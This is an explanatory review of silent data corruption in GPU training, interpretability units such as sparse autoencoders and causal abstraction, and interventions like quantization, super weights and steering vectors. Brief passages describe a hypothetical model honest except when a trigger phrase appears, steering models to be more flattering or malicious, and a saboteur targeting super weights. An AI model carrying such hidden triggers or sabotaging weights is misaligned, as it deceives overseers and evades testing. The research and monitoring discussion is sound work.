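A faulty chip can produce results that the rules of rounding don't allow. When it does so without signalling an error, this is called silent data corruption. The cause is often a manufacturing defect or wear, and some chips fail only at certain temperatures or under heavy load. According to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), such errors caused 1.4 per cent of the unexpected GPU interruptions while Meta trained its Llama 3 model. Google's Gemini team reported such an error every week or two.

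Meta counted six of these interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, or one for roughly every 400 years of running a single GPU. A company with thousands of GPUs has to deal with a problem that someone with one GPU can usually ignore. Meta's count leaves out any errors that nobody noticed.

Four studies of how such errors affect training obtained their faults in different ways. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) used 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's tests. The researchers paired each with a healthy machine running the same training, and fixed the order of every operation so that rounding could not cause differences between the two.

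The other three studies introduced faults deliberately. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications on a single GPU. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated defects in the circuits of an Nvidia GPU and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong results. They then reproduced such patterns in 7,664 training runs of small language models.

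*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) flipped random bits in the outputs of different components, with attention separated into three parts. In attention, the network compares a "query" for one token with the "keys" of others to calculate how much each should contribute, then adds up their "values" in those proportions.

| Study | Faults with no visible effect | Most sensitive parts | Detection |
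| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ma and colleagues | 3 of 15 machines in tests of single components | Varied between machines | Checksums were unreliable, so they recommend repeating calculations |
| Altenbernd and colleagues | Flips in 22 of 32 bit positions | Backward pass, high exponent bits | Look for jumps in the size of weight updates, then repeat the step |
| Tyagi and colleagues | 57 to 76 per cent of runs, depending on model and number format | Layer outputs, and gradients passed back between layers | Checks for invalid numbers, which miss some damage |
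| Xia and colleagues | No overall figure | Queries and keys in the forward pass, most gradients in the backward pass | Repeat the query and key calculations, and monitor the size of other results |

The proportion of harmless faults depends on what counts as an effect. In Altenbernd and colleagues' first experiment, only flips in the exponent did measurable harm. Flipping a high exponent bit can multiply a number by 65,536 or more, whereas flipping a bit in the digits changes it by at most half. But in their second experiment, every run with faults ended with different weights than the fault-free run did, including runs whose loss was normal.

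Tyagi and colleagues counted a run as unchanged if its final score for predicting text was within 1 per cent of normal. They also gave some of the larger models other language tests, and several groups that included models with near-normal scores did measurably worse than fault-free models. The figure of 57 to 76 per cent therefore probably overstates the share of faults that were harmless.

When Ma and colleagues trained models from scratch on faulty machines, the loss stayed almost normal, but the weights drifted away from those on healthy machines. The weights drifted at similar rates on most of the faulty machines, although some made errors far more often than others. This suggests that the faults started the drift but the training process largely determined its speed.

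Ma and colleagues also gave an existing model extra training on multiple-choice questions. Training on one faulty machine changed 42 per cent of the model's answers on a mathematics test, but training on a healthy machine with the data in a different order changed 57 per cent. Accuracy was similar in both cases. On another faulty machine, the loss jumped near the end of training for a reading test, and the resulting model got every question wrong. The loss made similar jumps earlier in training on two other machines, but those models recovered.

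The studies reached different conclusions about which parts of training are most sensitive to errors. Altenbernd and colleagues found that errors in the forward pass did little lasting harm, whereas Tyagi and colleagues found that they could do a lot. Tyagi and colleagues also found that errors in the gradients for the weights were mostly harmless, partly because their training averaged these gradients over 16 GPUs. Altenbernd and colleagues used one GPU, without this averaging, which may be why their backward pass looked so vulnerable. The two teams also corrupted different numbers in different patterns, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

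Xia and colleagues found that errors in the values caused large jumps in the loss that soon faded, while errors in the queries and keys hardly changed the loss at first but did more damage by the end of training. Researchers who ran only a short experiment, or looked only for sudden jumps, would miss much of this damage.

These differences affect how well detection works. Altenbernd and colleagues' method added about 1 per cent to training time and brought the loss back to normal in their tests. When Xia and colleagues tested it on the faults they were studying, it added 11 to 12 per cent and prevented only part of the damage. Xia and colleagues' own method added between 1.65 and 6.76 per cent and left the models almost as good as fault-free ones.

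Both teams switched off the artificial faults before repeating a step, so neither tested the case where a defective chip makes the same mistake twice. Ma and colleagues suggest repeating part of the work on a spare machine, which should avoid this problem.

### When to look below the equations

On healthy hardware, a network's equations are nearly enough to explain its probabilities or its average accuracy over many questions. They are less adequate for explaining the exact wording of a long reply. Adding the number format and the order of addition to the description fills nearly all of this gap, and both are details of the program. An investigator therefore rarely has to consider the transistors unless one of them is faulty.

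If a network does something surprising, a researcher can run it again with the same weights and input to check for rounding errors or hardware faults. First she can change the batch size or the number format. If the result changes, rounding is probably involved. Then she can fix the order of every operation and compare two machines of the same type. A difference between them suggests a faulty chip. If the surprising result appears in every run, she can look for its explanation in the weights and the input.

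Explaining how the weights got their exact values is harder, because one wrong sum during training can change all the later steps. After training, though, that error can affect the network's behaviour only through the finished weights, which anyone with access to the model can read.

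## Choosing the units in which to explain a neural network

Researchers can read every weight and activation in a trained neural network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that in this sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about the network, but these facts don't give anyone much understanding. A list of 70 billion weights describes a large language model completely, yet nobody could learn from the list why the model flatters its users. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain what networks do by what happens inside them, therefore need larger units than single weights, but they disagree about which ones to use.

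Franklin-Hall raised the same problem about the parts of a nerve cell. But neural network researchers have an advantage over biologists because they can set any activation to any value and repeat the experiment as often as they like.

### Candidate units

The simplest candidates are the network's own units, usually called neurons. Finding them takes no special method, and some correspond to recognisable things. In 2020 David Bau and colleagues described neurons in image networks that correspond to particular objects, such as trees, and showed that changing these neurons changed the networks' outputs.

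A feature is a pattern of activations that stands for one property, and it is usually spread over many neurons. Features can capture properties that no single neuron represents, and researchers often find them easier to label than neurons.

A circuit is a set of components that carry out a task together. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They traced the answer, "Mary", mainly to 26 attention heads, which carry out attention in parallel. Some of these heads detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to direct attention away from "John", and others copy the remaining name to the output. Of these candidates, circuits are the closest to what philosophers call mechanisms, because they include how the parts work together.

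Other researchers divide up the weights instead. The weights contain everything a network learned, whereas activations show only what it did with the inputs somebody tried. In 2025 Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed splitting a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, so that as few as possible are needed for any one input. They first tried this on very small networks whose correct components they already knew.

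An explanation can also describe the whole algorithm. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. The network represents each number as an angle and combines the angles with trigonometric identities. An algorithm like this is short, covers inputs nobody has tried, and could be the same in two networks with different weights.

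Finally, one can explain a model's behaviour in terms of traits such as honesty or a tendency to flatter. Users and developers often care about these traits, and anyone who can ask the model questions can measure them without looking inside it.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to treat their choice of unit as a hypothesis and test it against nearby alternatives. If a few neurons seem to carry some information, for example, a researcher can leave them out and check whether the rest carry it too. Neuroscientists did this in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. After excluding the neurons that responded selectively to the task an animal was doing, they could still identify the task from the remaining neurons.

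### Why single neurons often fail

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues described a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic. Saying that this neuron is active explains little, because the picture could show either a cat or a car.

One cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations can be negative, and has to represent three properties, A, B and C. It can give each property its own direction, 120 degrees apart:

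| Property | First neuron | Second neuron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a property, the next layer multiplies each of the two activations by the matching number in that property's row and adds the results. If only A is present, the check for A gives 1 and the checks for B and C give −0.5. Replacing negative numbers with zero then leaves 1 for A and 0 for B and C, which is correct. But the first neuron responds to all three properties and the second to two of them, so neither neuron represents a single property.

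The disadvantage is that properties interfere when they occur together. If A and B are both present, their activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the checks for A and B each give only about 0.5. Superposition therefore works best for properties that rarely occur together. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and found that the networks used superposition when each property was rare, but not when most properties were present most of the time. Larger layers have much more room, because a space with hundreds of dimensions has far more directions that are almost at right angles to one another than it has dimensions.

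A layer can also have polysemantic neurons without being overcrowded. Two neurons can represent two properties along the diagonals, so that each neuron responds to both. With or without overcrowding, the remedy is to look for directions instead of neurons.

### Looking for features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. If **x** is the list of activations, the autoencoder calculates

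f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are constants that the autoencoder learns, and σ is a function that sets most of the results to zero. Each number in f is a latent, and each column of W₂ is the direction belonging to one latent. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activations, and S(f) is a penalty that grows with the use of latents. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. To label a latent, researchers look at the text on which it is active. A latent that is active mainly on text about Albert Einstein gets the label "Einstein".

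Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units can't be divided further. They trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 small, which has 768 activations per token, using dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. On average, 35 to 44 latents were active at once.

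To test whether a dictionary was complete, they added latents to it from a larger one and measured the reconstruction error. Adding a latent whose direction was unlike any in the smaller dictionary usually reduced the error, so the latent carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. Adding one whose direction was similar to an existing latent's usually increased the error, because the reconstruction then included the same information twice. Comparing a dictionary of 768 latents with one of 1,536, they classed 657 of the larger one's latents as new, including one for the phrase "make sure".

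The latents of a larger dictionary can often be split into simpler ones, so a larger dictionary is not necessarily better. Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary, and it rewrote each direction as a combination of about four simpler ones on average. The "Einstein" direction became a mixture that included science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E. Given the labels of these simpler parts, a language model correctly chose which of five latents they belonged to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. However, the simpler directions accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the original ones.

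The penalty on using latents explains why large dictionaries contain mixtures. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, uses two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with a latent for each of the nine combinations uses only one latent, so it has a lower penalty, even if the network itself handles colour and shape separately.

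Dictionaries of the same size can differ too. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from a Llama 3 model, changing only the random starting values. With about 131,000 latents, around 30 per cent of the features were the same. Hu and colleagues cite later work in which individual features varied between autoencoders but the larger subspaces containing them were reproducible.

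These results show that sparse autoencoders don't yield a unique set of units, though networks may still have one. Leask and colleagues studied two fairly small language models and did not include the largest autoencoders. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task. This is sensible, because the choice between "red" and "scarlet" also depends on what we want to explain about a pigeon's pecking.

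A standard autoencoder is also trained only on activations, without information about how later layers use them. Colour and shape are the better units if one later neuron responds to blue things and another to squares, but the combination is also a reasonable unit if a later neuron responds only to blue squares. To find out which is the case, a researcher has to change the activations and see how later layers respond.

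### Swapping states between runs

Causal abstraction provides a way to do this. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm, makes corresponding changes to the algorithm and the network, and checks whether the two still give the same answers. This check resembles the test for a closed level, except that it compares the effects of interventions and not just predictions from recorded data.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and a researcher thinks it first computes S = x + y and then adds z. She runs it on the base input (1, 2, 3), and it outputs 6. Next she runs it on the source input (4, 5, 6) and records the activations she thinks carry S, which should now be 9. Then she runs the network on (1, 2, 3) again but replaces those activations with the recorded ones. If she is right, the network should add 9 and 3 and output 12. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention.

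An output of 6 would suggest that the activations she replaced make no difference, and an output of 15 would suggest that they carry the total of all three numbers. If they carried only one of the numbers, the output would be 9. An output of 12 would fit her hypothesis that they carry x + y, but it would also fit y + z or x + z, because each number in the source is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base. A source of (7, 5, 4) would distinguish these hypotheses, because the output should be 15 if the activations carry x + y, 10 if they carry y + z, and 13 if they carry x + z.

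She therefore needs to try many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of these swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If they agree after 940 of 1,000 swaps, the accuracy is 94 per cent. If the base and source were always identical, the swaps would change nothing, and the accuracy would only measure how often the network gets the answer right.

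S may not have a neuron of its own. Suppose the network has two hidden neurons, which skip the usual nonlinear step:

h₁ = x + y + 2z

h₂ = x + y − 2z

output = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂

The output always equals x + y + z. On (1, 2, 3) the activations are 9 and −3, and on (4, 5, 6) they are 21 and −3. Copying the first activation from the (4, 5, 6) run into the (1, 2, 3) run changes the output from 6 to 15, and copying the second leaves it at 6. However, S is the average of the two activations, and the difference between them depends only on z. If the researcher raises the average from 3 to 9 and keeps the difference at 12, the activations become 15 and 3, and the output is 12.

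Distributed alignment search is a method for finding such directions automatically. It treats the activations in a layer as a point in space and searches for a rotation after which some of the coordinates behave like S. A training program adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, until the swaps give the results that the algorithm predicts. The researcher then measures the accuracy on swaps not used in training.

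Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe an example using a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The network is given two pairs of objects and should output yes if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair, then compares the two results. Researchers could not match this algorithm to sets of individual neurons in a trained network, but they could match it to the network after rotating the axes used to describe the neurons' activations.

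### Algorithms that fit too easily

The test becomes almost useless if it allows any reversible mapping, rather than only rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, such mappings can match every algorithm that solves a task to every network that solves it.

The main conditions are that no two possible inputs produce the same activations in any layer, that each layer can still lead to every possible output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables. The activations then identify the input, so an unrestricted mapping can work like an enormous lookup table. For any swap, the table gives activations that make the network produce the answer the algorithm requires.

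The small adding network doesn't meet these conditions, because (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) give it the same activations. No mapping can make it match an algorithm that starts with y + z, because that algorithm needs to add x by itself afterwards, and the hidden neurons don't record x separately from y. Ruling out algorithms this way won't help much with language models, because their activations seem to preserve nearly all the information about their input.

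Sutter and colleagues also showed that training can find such mappings in practice. Using sentences like the one about Mary and John, they mapped language models from the Pythia family to an algorithm that determines the order in which the names appear and then chooses a name accordingly. A flexible nonlinear mapping reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent on models with random weights. These models had not learned anything, so the accuracy must have come mostly from the mapping.

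They found a similar problem in a network trained to compare pairs of objects. With rotations, accuracy dropped sharply in the last of the network's three layers, which would suggest that the results of the two comparisons are easier to find in earlier layers. But with nonlinear mappings, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so where a variable seems to be depends partly on the mapping.

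One reply is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues found that in the largest Pythia model they tested, the accuracy of linear mappings rose at roughly the same time as the model learned the task, as one would hope. They considered this suggestive but could not give a principled reason to prefer linear mappings. A purely linear search would also miss information in some networks. In 2024 Róbert Csordás and colleagues found small networks that recorded a symbol's identity by the direction of a pattern and the symbol's position in a sequence by the pattern's size.

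Linear mappings can also find variables that a network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some of them link causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. A different adding network shows how this might happen:

h₁ = x + y

h₂ = x + y + z

output = h₂

The first neuron has no effect on the output. But if the researcher defines S as h₁ and z as h₂ − h₁, she can't change S while keeping z the same unless she also changes h₂. Setting S to 9 and leaving z at 3 makes h₂ equal 12, so the network passes this test and every other one. She might conclude that the output depends on the first neuron, when she actually changed the output through the second.

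Allowing only rotations would exclude this case, but that restriction is somewhat arbitrary. If we doubled the first neuron's activation in the earlier network and halved the output's weight on it, the outputs would stay the same, but no rotation would pass the test for every pair of inputs. A linear change of coordinates also turns either network into the other, so anyone who allows all linear mappings has to say that both networks compute x + y first, or that neither does.

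Geiger and colleagues instead suggest that the theorem is partly good news, because its proof gives a recipe for controlling a network through the variables of a simple algorithm, and control is much of what we want from a causal explanation. They accept that the recipe may be too complicated for anyone to use. They also argue that we usually want an explanation to predict what a network will do with new inputs, and that we have no reason to expect an arbitrary mapping to do so.

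Sutter and colleagues' own results support this argument. Their mapping had low accuracy on sentences with names that were not in its training data. By contrast, Jing Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that variables they had located with linear mappings helped to predict whether language models would answer correctly on unfamiliar versions of a task. Prediction on new inputs seems to be the best available test, because researchers don't have to agree in advance on which mappings are allowed. They do have to choose inputs that differ enough from the training data. Sutter and colleagues' mappings worked well on new sentences with familiar names, so a test that used only those sentences would have missed the problem.

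### Several circuits for one behaviour

Circuits have a similar problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every possible explanation. They found several circuits that could each reproduce a network's behaviour, and several ways to interpret each circuit. More than one algorithm also passed the tests of causal abstraction, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

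*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that perfect agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. To show that, a researcher has to assign separate parts of the network to separate variables, and more than one assignment may work.

Finding more than one circuit for the same task may be less of a problem than it sounds. A network with spare capacity may contain several circuits that can each do the task, much as a person can manage with either kidney. We can often tell whether two proposed circuits are competing explanations by comparing what each predicts if someone damages one of them or gives the network an input outside the original set. An experiment can decide between them if the predictions differ, and if they never do, it matters little which one we use.

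Tiny networks that compute one logical function are also an unusually hard case, because they do so little that many explanations fit their behaviour. A language model uses the same components for thousands of tasks, which should rule out some explanations of any one task. But it has far more components to combine, and nobody can list all the possible explanations to check.

### Starting from the parts or from the behaviour

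Most of this work is an attempt to explain behaviour by building up from small parts. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers should mostly work in the other direction. They compare large networks to brains and the weather, which people study successfully without following every neuron or molecule. They also doubt that anyone can compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation short enough for a person to understand.

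They point to disappointing results. In 2023 Tom Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, answers multiple-choice questions. They identified attention heads that pick out the letter of the correct answer, but their explanation of how these heads work held only partly when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters. In 2025 another team at the company reported that classifiers based on sparse autoencoders were worse than a simple linear classifier at detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests. The team then made this line of research a lower priority.

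Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer methods that start from a concept such as honesty. A researcher can compare a model's activations when it is honest and when it isn't, find a direction that separates the two, and use it to monitor or steer the model. Like autoencoders, these methods look inside the network, and they often use the same kind of direction. But the researcher chooses the concept in advance instead of labelling whatever an autoencoder finds.

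Their argument about compression is persuasive for an explanation of everything a model does, but much less so for a single behaviour, which may be as easy to isolate as the knee reflex. Supporters of bottom-up work could also reply that the field is young and that one method's failure is little evidence that the next will fail, though this reply gets weaker with each failure. They would have a stronger reply if they showed that knowing a model's features or circuits lets them predict mistakes that ordinary testing misses, and do so better than with methods that take less work, such as linear classifiers. It would also help if independent teams regularly found the same parts.

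The top-down approach needs different evidence. A trait is a useful unit if measuring it in some situations predicts how a model will behave in quite different ones. Suppose someone trains a model to be honest except when a prompt contains a certain phrase. On ordinary tests it gets the same honesty score as a model without this exception, but the two behave differently when the phrase appears. If such leaks are rare, or if monitoring a direction for honesty reliably catches them, traits may be enough for many purposes. If they are common, researchers will have to identify what differs inside the two models.

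Other researchers want to combine levels. In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), Zhonghao He and colleagues arrange methods from neuroscience according to Marr's three levels and argue that researchers need all of them. On this view, understanding the task helps to narrow down the possible algorithms, and understanding the components helps to choose between those that remain. The argument is plausible but easy to agree with, since few people on either side think that a single level is enough for every question. Cases where work at one level corrected a mistake at another would strengthen it.

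Hu and colleagues mention a finding that fits this approach well. In some language models, the algorithm that a circuit carries out stays roughly the same during training and across model sizes, even though the components involved change. A researcher would miss this stable algorithm by studying only the components, where the mechanism would seem to keep disappearing, or only the behaviour, which would not reveal that the algorithm exists.

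In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose another kind of unit. They expect a mathematical theory of how networks learn, called learning mechanics, that would describe averages and other coarse quantities, as physics does for a gas. One such quantity is the loss on new data, which often falls along a simple curve as the network or its training data grows. They also cite simplified networks whose training can be solved exactly, and limits, such as infinitely wide layers, that make the mathematics easier.

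They see mechanistic interpretability as the biology of deep learning and their own theory as its physics, so they don't regard the two as rivals. An engineer can use a loss curve to predict how good a larger model will be on average, but not to explain why it flatters a particular user. The best evidence for the theory would be accurate predictions about a network that nobody has trained yet. If the theory could also predict which features a network will learn from given data, it might help settle which units are real. For now it is mostly a research programme, although its supporters can point to laws that already work for some coarse quantities.

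Hu and colleagues argue that the field's main weakness is how researchers draw conclusions from their results, whichever units they prefer. They want researchers to keep several questions separate. Finding information in a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it, since language models can encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require. If changing a component changes the network's behaviour, the component matters, but several accounts of what it does may still be possible. Researchers may also know what each component does without knowing how the components depend on one another. The answers may depend on the method of measurement, or hold for only one model.

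This advice is sound. It would have prevented some of the mistakes in this field, and it would also have kept anyone from labelling transistors "Donkey Kong transistors". Hu and colleagues support it mainly with examples from the history of neuroscience, where researchers learned these distinctions slowly. A more direct test would be to collect older claims about features and circuits, record which of these questions each study had answered, and check whether claims from studies that answered more of them held up better in new models.

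## Changing a network's components to change or diagnose its behaviour

Researchers can use a network's components to change its behaviour without first agreeing on the right units of explanation. They can delete a layer, round the weights or add numbers to the activations, then compare the network's behaviour before and after. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that a way of dividing a network that helps control its outputs may not be the best one for detecting deception. Most single components give little control because the network works almost as well without them, though changing a very few ruins nearly everything the network does.

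### How much damage a network tolerates

Engineers often round a model's weights to save memory. Language models usually store each weight in 16 bits. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, and a 3-bit weight only eight. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) tested the effect of rounding on models that write out their reasoning. Rounding to 4 bits lowered the average accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion weights by 1.4 percentage points, while rounding to 3 bits lowered it by at least 3 points. Larger models tend to lose less accuracy from rounding. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026), a model with 30 billion weights lost less than 4 points on most reasoning tasks at 4 bits, while one with 4 billion lost far more on a difficult mathematics competition.

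Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) found that rounding the weights of two small language models to 6 bits did not reduce their accuracy on multiple-choice questions. But the models' answers often depended on the order of the options even before rounding, and the answers became less stable with every bit removed.

Rounding some weights also reduces accuracy much more than rounding others. Schroeder (2026), in *Why Sub-4-Bit Vision CNNs Collapse*, rounded the weights of an image classifier that was right 72.9 per cent of the time. With 8-bit weights it lost almost no accuracy, but with 4-bit weights its accuracy fell to 23.0 per cent. Keeping 0.34 per cent of the weights at 8 bits, all in sensitive early filters, brought accuracy back up to 66.0 per cent.

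Unusually large weights are one reason for such losses. If a group of weights lies between −1 and 1, simple rounding places 16 evenly spaced levels across that range, about 0.13 apart. If the group also contains a single weight of 10, the levels must cover the range from −1 to 10 and are about 0.73 apart. Only three of them fall between −1 and 1, so rounding removes most of the differences between the other weights.

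Removing whole layers is a harsher test. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models, then retrained them on answers from the intact versions. A Llama model with 8 billion weights kept nearly 90 per cent of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but 63.4 per cent on tasks where it had to write the answer, such as mathematics problems or code.

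A longer answer gives a model more chances to go wrong, but this doesn't fully explain the difference. Shrestha and colleagues also removed single layers and tested the models on sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, checking only the first token of the answer. Removing some of Llama's middle layers still made it much worse at these sums. Removing a particular layer from a Qwen model caused many more unmatched brackets in its code. News summaries mostly stayed about as good as before.

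These results make it misleading to call a layer redundant without naming the task. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) similarly found that early layers mattered most for retrieving information and predicting text, while middle and later layers mattered more for reasoning.

### Super weights

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found single weights that whole models depend on. They set one such weight to zero in Llama-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, then measured the model's accuracy on seven tests and its perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 6 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between six equally likely tokens.

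| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Super weight set to zero, its large activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

The super weight is in an early layer, where it multiplies a large activation and produces an enormous one. Later layers receive this activation almost unchanged, because each layer adds its results to those of the layers before instead of replacing them. Without the super weight, the model gives too much probability to common words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81 per cent, but with the weight removed the most probable word was "the", at 9 per cent. Restoring the large activation but not the weight recovered only about 42 per cent of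 the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the output in other ways.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the experiment on ten models. Deleting the super weights that Yu and colleagues had listed made five of the models collapse. Yu and colleagues had listed none for the other five, so Subramanian and colleagues deleted two of each model's largest weights, which had no measurable effect. They conclude that not all language models depend on super weights in this way. But Yu and colleagues identify super weights by sudden jumps in activation, and the super weight in Llama-7B isn't its largest weight. The five negative results therefore show that size is a poor guide to which weights are super weights, and leave open whether those models have any.

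Other evidence suggests that models in the same families do have very sensitive parts. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for critical neurons in 21 models. They added noise to a model's input, ranked its neurons by how much their activations changed, and then switched off the top neurons one by one until perplexity rose at least tenfold. Switching off between three and nine neurons was enough in the Llama and Gemma models, whose families had seemed robust in the other study.

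Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France while switching off up to three critical neurons. With the first off, the model still gave "Paris" a probability of 74 per cent. The probability fell to 46 per cent with two off and to 0.0005 per cent with all three off, a combined effect that switching off one neuron at a time could easily have missed.

Mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of many subnetworks called experts, may be less fragile. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are critical in such models. But when Wesel (2025) looked for single critical weights in four of these models, in the company blog post *Language models are getting harder to kill*, only a Qwen3 model had any. Spreading the work over many experts may prevent any one weight from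 becoming critical, though four models are too few to establish this.

A hardware fault that affects one weight at random would almost never hit a super weight, because the model has billions of other weights, but a saboteur could search for one.

Super weights are much less useful for improving a model. Subramanian and colleagues trained only 4,096 weights in a small model, chosen by size, and its accuracy on a four-choice science test fell from 61 to 26 per cent, about the level of guessing. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights from the same kind of layer, accuracy rose to 64 per cent, although they ran this comparison only once. A super weight also explains very little about any particular reply.

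### Steering

Steering is a gentler intervention, in which a researcher adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations while it runs. Suppose she wants a model to flatter people more, and looks at two neurons. Their average activations are 2.0 and 0.5 on flattering replies, and 1.2 and 0.9 on frank ones. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives the steering vector, 0.8 and −0.4. If the activations during a new run are 1.0 and 1.0, adding twice the vector changes them to 2.6 and 0.2. Subtracting the vector once instead gives 0.2 and 1.4, which should make the model franker. The arithmetic is the same for real vectors, which have thousands of numbers.

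In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, automated this to produce what they call persona vectors. They start with a short description of a trait, such as flattery, malice or a tendency to make up facts. A language model writes pairs of instructions, one asking for the trait and one for its absence, along with questions likely to bring it out. The model under study answers the questions under both instructions. Another model scores the answers, and the researchers discard any that don't follow their instruction. They average the activations over the remaining answers in each group and subtract one average from the other to get the vector. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the method lets engineers control and monitor traits without retraining the model.

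Adding the vectors made two open models more malicious, more flattering or more likely to make things up. The researchers also used the vectors for diagnosis. They measured how far a model's activations pointed along a trait's vector just before it replied, and this predicted how strongly the reply would show the trait. The prediction was more reliable for obvious differences, such as those between prompts that encouraged the trait and prompts that discouraged it, than for subtle ones.

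A researcher who changes a trait in a network has to measure side effects as well as the trait. When Chen and colleagues subtracted a vector to suppress a trait that training had introduced, the models also did worse on a general knowledge test. Adding the vector during training and removing it afterwards limited the unwanted change with less harm to general knowledge. This worked because, while the vector was present, moving the weights towards the trait did less to reduce the training loss.

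The two groups of texts may also differ in more than the intended trait. If the flattering replies are also more cheerful, the vector will make the model more cheerful as well as more flattering. This is an ordinary case of a fat-handed intervention. Better-matched texts would reduce the problem.

Steering isn't always the best way to control a model. In 2025 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared several methods on two Gemma models and found that asking for a concept in the prompt worked better than any of them, but differences of averages did very well at detecting concepts. The case for steering vectors is therefore stronger for monitoring than for control, except where a prompt can't work, such as when a developer wants to limit what a model learns in training.

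### When an intervention works through the wrong pathway

An intervention can change a network's behaviour exactly as a researcher predicted and still mislead her about how the network normally works. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda gave a very small example. A network receives a number x and has three hidden neurons:

h₁ = x

h₂ = 0

h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x and comes entirely through the third neuron. The first neuron records x, but no later part of the network uses that neuron. The second neuron could affect the output, but its value is always zero, so its pathway is dormant.

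Suppose a researcher thinks that the sum of the first two neurons carries x, and tests this with an interchange intervention. On an input of 3 the activations are 3, 0 and 3, and on an input of 5 they are 5, 0 and 5. She runs the network on 3 and raises the sum of the first two activations from 3 to 5, while keeping their difference at 3. The activations become 4, 1 and 3, and the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, as she predicted. Her prediction also holds for any other pair of inputs. But her change has sent information from the first neuron, which does not affect the output, into a pathway through the second neuron that the network never normally uses, while the third neuron has stayed at 3.

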